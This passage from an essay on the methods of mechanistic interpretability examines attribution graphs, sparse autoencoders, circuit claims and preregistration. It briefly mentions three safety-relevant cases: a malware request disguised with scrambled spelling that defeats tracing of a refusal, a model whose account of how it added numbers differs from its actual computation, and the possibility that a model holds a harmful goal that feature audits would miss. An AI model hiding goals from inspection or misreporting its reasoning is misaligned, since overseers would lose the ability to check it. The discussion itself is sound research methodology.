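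They give the example of two small systems, one with feedback between its units and one without, that respond to inputs in exactly the same way, so testing inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units takes about four trials to reach the same odds.

The method also worked on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, where He, Wu and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. They found some unique answers. In each of five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of attention heads was enough to carry the answer to questions like the one about Juana and Kristi.

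The certified claims are narrow, however. A typical one is that some set of at most two heads is sufficient, meaning that copying those heads' activations from another prompt switches the answer in more than a chosen share of cases. This doesn't specify what the heads compute. The result also depends on the chosen share, and at 95% some of the five versions needed three heads.

No experiment can decide between explanations that always make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. The two cut-offs for the XOR neuron are a milder case. We already know the neuron's output for every input, so we would learn nothing more about the network by choosing between "neither" and "not both". This kind of underdetermination is harmless as long as nobody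 reports one of the labels as a discovery.

### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without first stating what the interpretation is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

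To test this, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether each network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network. Two sets of activations are alike if a linear transformation turns one approximately into the other. The score, called congruity, is 0 if the variant is always the closer match and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

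Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between a sorting network and a counting network.

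They then compared language models on prompts like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The congruity scores fit this division, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, two of the Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, and nobody knows why.

Newton's Moon test had the same form, since it showed that two forces were the same without explaining either. Such a conclusion is useful because it lets researchers carry an explanation from a small model to a large one. But they still have to explain the small model, and may find several explanations that fit. Sun and Toneva also need to know which components lie outside the circuit before they can make their variants. Whether two networks share an interpretation also depends on the chosen level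 of detail, because at a coarse enough level any two with the same outputs do.

None of these methods generally singles out one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues list papers that write of discovering "the circuit" for a task as though there could be only one. Researchers can often establish weaker claims: that a certain pair of heads is sufficient, that some features share a subspace, or that two models work alike at a given level of detail. Méloux and colleagues accept that this may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a model. But alternatives can matter even for control, because an engineer who disables one set of neurons to stop a harmful behaviour needs to know whether another set can still produce it.

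## Assumptions between an explanation and the network, and when to withdraw the explanation

A researcher can apply Whewell's two conditions to any explanation that fits the data by asking how many untested assumptions lie between the explanation and the network, and what result would make its author withdraw it. Attribution graphs are a good case for the first question because the researchers who make them describe every step in detail.

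### From the network to the graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method at Anthropic, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When that model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Producing the graph takes five steps, each of which adds an assumption, so it is a less direct picture of the model than it looks.

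The researchers first replace the model's MLPs, whose neurons are hard to interpret, with a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations at one point in a network, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. Both use only a few features at a time. In the cross-layer version, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. The researchers call the result a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement matched the original's top prediction on half of a set of fairly hard prompts.

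The two models could agree perfectly and still reach their answers in different ways. On a prompt that pairs capitals with countries, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder did not show this. If the reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder's simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

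The second step is to freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each head draws on each earlier token, at their values in the original run. The direct effect of one feature on another is then an activation times a weight, but the graph can no longer explain why a head attended where it did, which is sometimes exactly what needs explaining. For example, given three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on tokens following "(b)", but didn't show how the model had picked 1945.

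For the prompt they are studying, the researchers add error terms that correct whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer. The corrected replacement model then matches the original's output exactly, however bad the transcoder is. Brown's Great Empirical Term corrected his theory of the Moon in the same way, but he used one term for all his observations, while the researchers compute new ones for every prompt. In one test, someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Almost everything in the graph above the disguised words was error, so nobody could trace the source of the model's refusal.

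A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. In one example, the default setting left 55 nodes, which accounted for 70% of the input to the important ones. Keeping 236 nodes raised this to 87%.

Finally, people label the surviving features by reading texts on which they are active, and group together those that seem to have the same role. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition, because they could run every sum of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature was active. They found numerous mistakes, such as labeling a feature as active for any sum ending in 5 when it was active only for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be much less reliable for something like refusal, where they can't run every case.

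### What the interventions check

Lindsey and colleagues call the graphs hypotheses and test them on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the features still belong to the substitute, but the answer comes from the original model. If the graph were wrong, its predicted effects would tend not to appear.

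This is good evidence for a Texas step but much weaker evidence for the rest of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually alter a whole group of features at once, check only whether the effects go in the right direction, and try several layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. In a finer test, they made the same change to the replacement model and the original. One layer later the two responses were similar, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the procedure holds activations in the altered layers at values that the graph already implies. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual output.

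The addition example shows the strength and limits of these tests. On 36 + 59, one path in the graph estimates a sum near 92, and another looks up the last digit of 6 + 9, which is 5. Together they favour 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which is a different process from learning to add.

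The graph is better supported. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer to 98 and left the tens digit alone, as one would expect if separate paths handle the size of the sum and its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues also mention the idea that the model was now adding 9 to itself, which gives a last digit of 8, but they warn readers not to rely on it. If that idea were right, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

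A better test came from text that wasn't an arithmetic problem. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Their explanation of the feature came from plain sums but also held for a citation, which is the kind of agreement between different classes of facts that Whewell asked for.

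These successes are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. A published graph is therefore fair evidence that the steps it shows exist on that prompt, but the network may also use steps that the graph leaves out.

### Fewer assumptions, or different ones

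Later work has removed some of these suppositions. Four months after the first graphs, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described how to explain attention patterns by the features that produce them and include that explanation in the graph. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Anyone with eight large graphics processors can use the open software in *CLT-Forge* (2026) to train a cross-layer transcoder for a billion-weight model in 17 hours.

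Researchers also report more often how closely their substitute matches the original model. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the substitute for the smallest of four models agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. The paper concludes that a poor substitute cannot explain why a certain kind of circuit was missing at that size. However, a substitute can produce the same outputs as the original and still compute them differently.

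Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, don't need a list of features but rely on a different assumption. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few phrases of English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds, and the rebuilt activations recover about 60% to 80% of the variation. Šekrst and Geld object that this training rewards descriptions that identify an activation, whether or not they are true of it.

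Anthropic tested some descriptions by intervention. Where a description indicated that the model was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which shows that the edited content can influence the output. Šekrst and Geld's point still applies to the many descriptions that nobody tests this way.

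### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment. Researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity because they had not corrected for testing thousands of places in the brain. The equivalent for neural networks is to run an interpretability method on a network with random weights.

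In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 7 billion weights, and to randomised copies of them. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated the feature. Using only the description, it then judged whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, descriptions of features from the trained and random networks scored about equally well. When the researchers fed in fresh noise for every token, so that the same word never had the same input twice, scores fell nearly to chance.

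The noise test suggests why random networks do so well. A random network treats each word consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on one word, such as "river", and that feature can be described accurately. Heap and colleagues found that, in every layer of the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

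The experiment shows that a high average labelling score does not establish that a sparse autoencoder has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones. Their result also does not count against the Texas experiment, because a network with random weights has no correct answer to change.

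A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason to doubt the method. It kept the language model trained but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They also scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that involves intervention, using features to edit particular facts. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four standard autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones.

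One of the "random" baselines was only partly random, because each direction could move up to about 37° from its random starting point. A direction that has moved that far can have a cosine of 0.6 with a new direction learned in training, whereas two unrelated directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. That autoencoder could therefore still learn a good deal. Even so, Korznikov and colleagues have shown that an autoencoder can score high on the usual tests with features that are quite far from the best ones available.

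### Could the features be the wrong units?

All these methods assume that features are worth looking for. Plenty of evidence supports a weak form of this assumption, that networks represent some things as directions in activation space. The strong feature hypothesis is that networks do essentially all their computation using such directions, and that a person could understand the meaning of each one separately. If this were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model, and one could check the model for safety by going through the list.

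There are good reasons to doubt that every part of a network can be labelled from the texts on which it is active. A program that repeats an operation ten times may keep a counter, which matters to the calculation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. If a network had a similar part, nobody could label it by reading those texts. They would first have to understand the procedure that uses it.

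A network may also have knowledge that no particular part of it represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can represent something tacitly, by being disposed to act in the right way, without containing a symbol for it. For example, a chess program may choose a move after searching thousands of continuations. It stores the choice somewhere, but the reasons for it are spread over the whole search. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as if it were trying to reproduce as often as possible, but it contains no representation of that aim. A model could likewise pursue a harmful goal consistently without having a feature for it, and a search through its features would then wrongly suggest that it was harmless.

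This argument shows that a dangerous goal could take this form, but nobody has yet shown that one does in a real model. The strong hypothesis also has a problem that Whewell would have recognised. Its defenders can answer any counterexample by broadening the definition of "feature". They can extend it from a single direction to a curve or a subspace, such as the one in which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its character count, and then to anything that plays a part in the computation. The followers of Descartes did the same with "vortex". Each change may be reasonable, but anyone who makes one should say that the earlier version of the hypothesis was false.

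### The circuit for the indirect object

Claims about circuits are usually specific enough for later researchers to retest. The most thoroughly retested is Kevin Wang and colleagues' 2022 account of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They concluded that some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 heads. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with average values, it kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

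When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, the model's preference for that name hardly fell, because other heads took over. They added these "backup" heads to the circuit. This turned out to be a discovery, since other researchers then found the same kind of self-repair in other models, although at the time it could have looked like an ad hoc addition to save the explanation.

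In 2023, Jack Merullo and colleagues tested the account on a task it was not designed to explain. They gave a larger GPT-2 model a list of coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. About 78% of the heads in the circuit for this task were also in the circuit for names. The model was right only 49.6% of the time, and comparing the circuits suggested that a few heads in the middle layers were not doing what they did for names. When the researchers adjusted four of these heads to behave as the account implied they should, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

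Another test contradicted part of the account. In 2024 Jatin Nainani and colleagues wrote prompts in which both names appear twice. A procedure that rejects the repeated name should fail on these, because it would reject both. The circuit still gave the right answer, and Nainani's team found that it used the same heads with some extra connections. This result is consistent with the claim that these heads perform the task, but not with the simple description of their procedure. Anyone who had asserted that description as the general rule should have withdrawn it.

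The score of 87% is less informative than it looks, because such faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers disable the rest of the network, as Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in the same year. Researchers can set the other activations to zero, replace them with averages, or copy them from another prompt, and they can do this to whole components or only to the connections between them. If a circuit works only when the rest of the network supplies some steady signal, it will pass a test that uses averages, which preserve the signal, and fail one that uses zeros, which remove it. The 12 neurons that Yavuz tested on questions about capital cities behaved this way.

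A low score under one kind of ablation is therefore a reason to narrow the claim about a circuit, from sufficiency in general to sufficiency when the rest of the network is in its usual state, rather than to abandon the circuit altogether. Barez and colleagues add that some scores of this type can rise far above 1 or fall below 0, so they are not always proportions.

### DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders

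Researchers can also withdraw from a method. In March 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders the year before, reported disappointing results on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. Probes built on autoencoder features did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team said it would give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but keep using them as a tool.

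Lakatos's distinction between refuting a theory and rejecting it fits this decision. The results refuted a prediction about usefulness but did not show that the features were unreal. The team did not need to settle whether they were real before moving its effort elsewhere.

Kenny Peng and colleagues defended sparse autoencoders a few months later, arguing that they are poor at acting on concepts researchers can already name but good at discovering ones researchers cannot name. Someone looking for a known concept, such as harmful intent, can collect examples and train a probe, but this is not possible for a concept nobody has identified.

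The reply gives up the ground that was lost, but it also makes a new claim that could turn out to be false. Anthropic's work on rhyming provides some support, using features from the closely related transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model improvises each line of a couplet and picks a rhyme when it reaches the end. The graph instead showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing these features at the line break altered the last word, and changing them at any other token had no effect. The researchers gave up the improvisation hypothesis for this poem. (They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may still improvise in others.)

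Peng and colleagues also cite the use of sparse autoencoders to find patterns in large collections of text. This is a real use, but it is weak evidence about mechanisms. A feature can help someone find a pattern in restaurant reviews even if the network that processed them never uses that feature.

### Two kinds of repair

When an account of a mechanism fails a test, a researcher can nearly always change it so that it fits again. They can drop the prompts on which it failed, or they can add components. Adding components eventually works, because a circuit that contains the whole network reproduces its behaviour perfectly. If adding ten heads raises a faithfulness score from 70% to 90%, the increase is little evidence for the new account until the researcher checks how much ten random heads would have raised the score.

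A good repair to an explanation makes a prediction that the researcher can test on facts not used to make the repair. The backup heads suggested that self-repair might occur elsewhere. After McCracken and colleagues loosened their account of modular addition, it still predicted how slowly the number of frequencies should grow with the modulus.

Narrowing a claim to the prompts on which it works can be honest if the author reports that the wider claim failed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a rule that would discourage narrowing a claim without reporting this failure. Under this rule, a claim counts as confirmed only after it passes the same tests on a different kind of prompt from those that suggested it.

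### Naming the refuting result in advance

Whewell's second condition is hard to enforce because it depends on the author's willingness to give up the explanation. It is much easier to enforce if the author writes down beforehand which result would count against the claim. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists what this requires: a stable unit to intervene on, a predicted effect, and clear criteria for success or failure. It adds that many current accounts of mechanisms don't meet these requirements.

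Suppose a researcher claims that a model answers questions like the one about Dallas through features for the state. Before running any experiments, she could choose the features, the layer and 100 new prompts, and publish the following commitments. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Result | What she withdraws |
|---|---|
| Swapping in another state's features produces that state's capital on fewer than 50 prompts | The claim that these features carry the state to the next step |
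| Suppressing the state features harms the answer no more than suppressing random features | The claim that the model depends on these features in particular |
| The swap works on the original wording but fails when she rephrases the question | The claim about such questions in general, keeping the one about the tested wording |

The random features in the second row should match the chosen ones in number and layer, as in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Otherwise a difference might only show that some layers are more sensitive than others.

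Fixing the layer matters because trying several layers makes a chance pass more likely. Suppose an irrelevant group of features has a 5% chance of passing a test at any one layer. Someone who tries 17 layers and reports the best has a 58% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁷) of finding a pass. This calculation assumes the layers are independent, which they are not, so the real figure would be lower. Lindsey and colleagues took a useful precaution by choosing their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, though they say they did not formally preregister their hypotheses.

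*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives "this circuit implements indirect-object identification" as an example of a claim that a sceptical reader cannot verify. It set numerical thresholds before its analysis so that nobody could quietly turn a failed claim into a weaker one, and it credits them with three of its most useful results. One was that attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effects of patching, gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training. With looser criteria, the researchers might have explained this away.

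Other fields already do this. Psychologists adopted preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that interpretability researchers learn from them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, requires developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered those criteria in advance.

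Advance commitments do not settle every case. Barez and colleagues admit that thresholds for success may have little theoretical basis. A prediction can also fail when the explanation is right, as when Newton's first calculation about the Moon went wrong because he used the wrong size for the Earth. Similarly, a replacement model may approximate the network poorly on the prompt being tested. The researcher can allow for this by listing beforehand the faults that would excuse a failure, then checking for the same faults on the prompts where her prediction succeeded.
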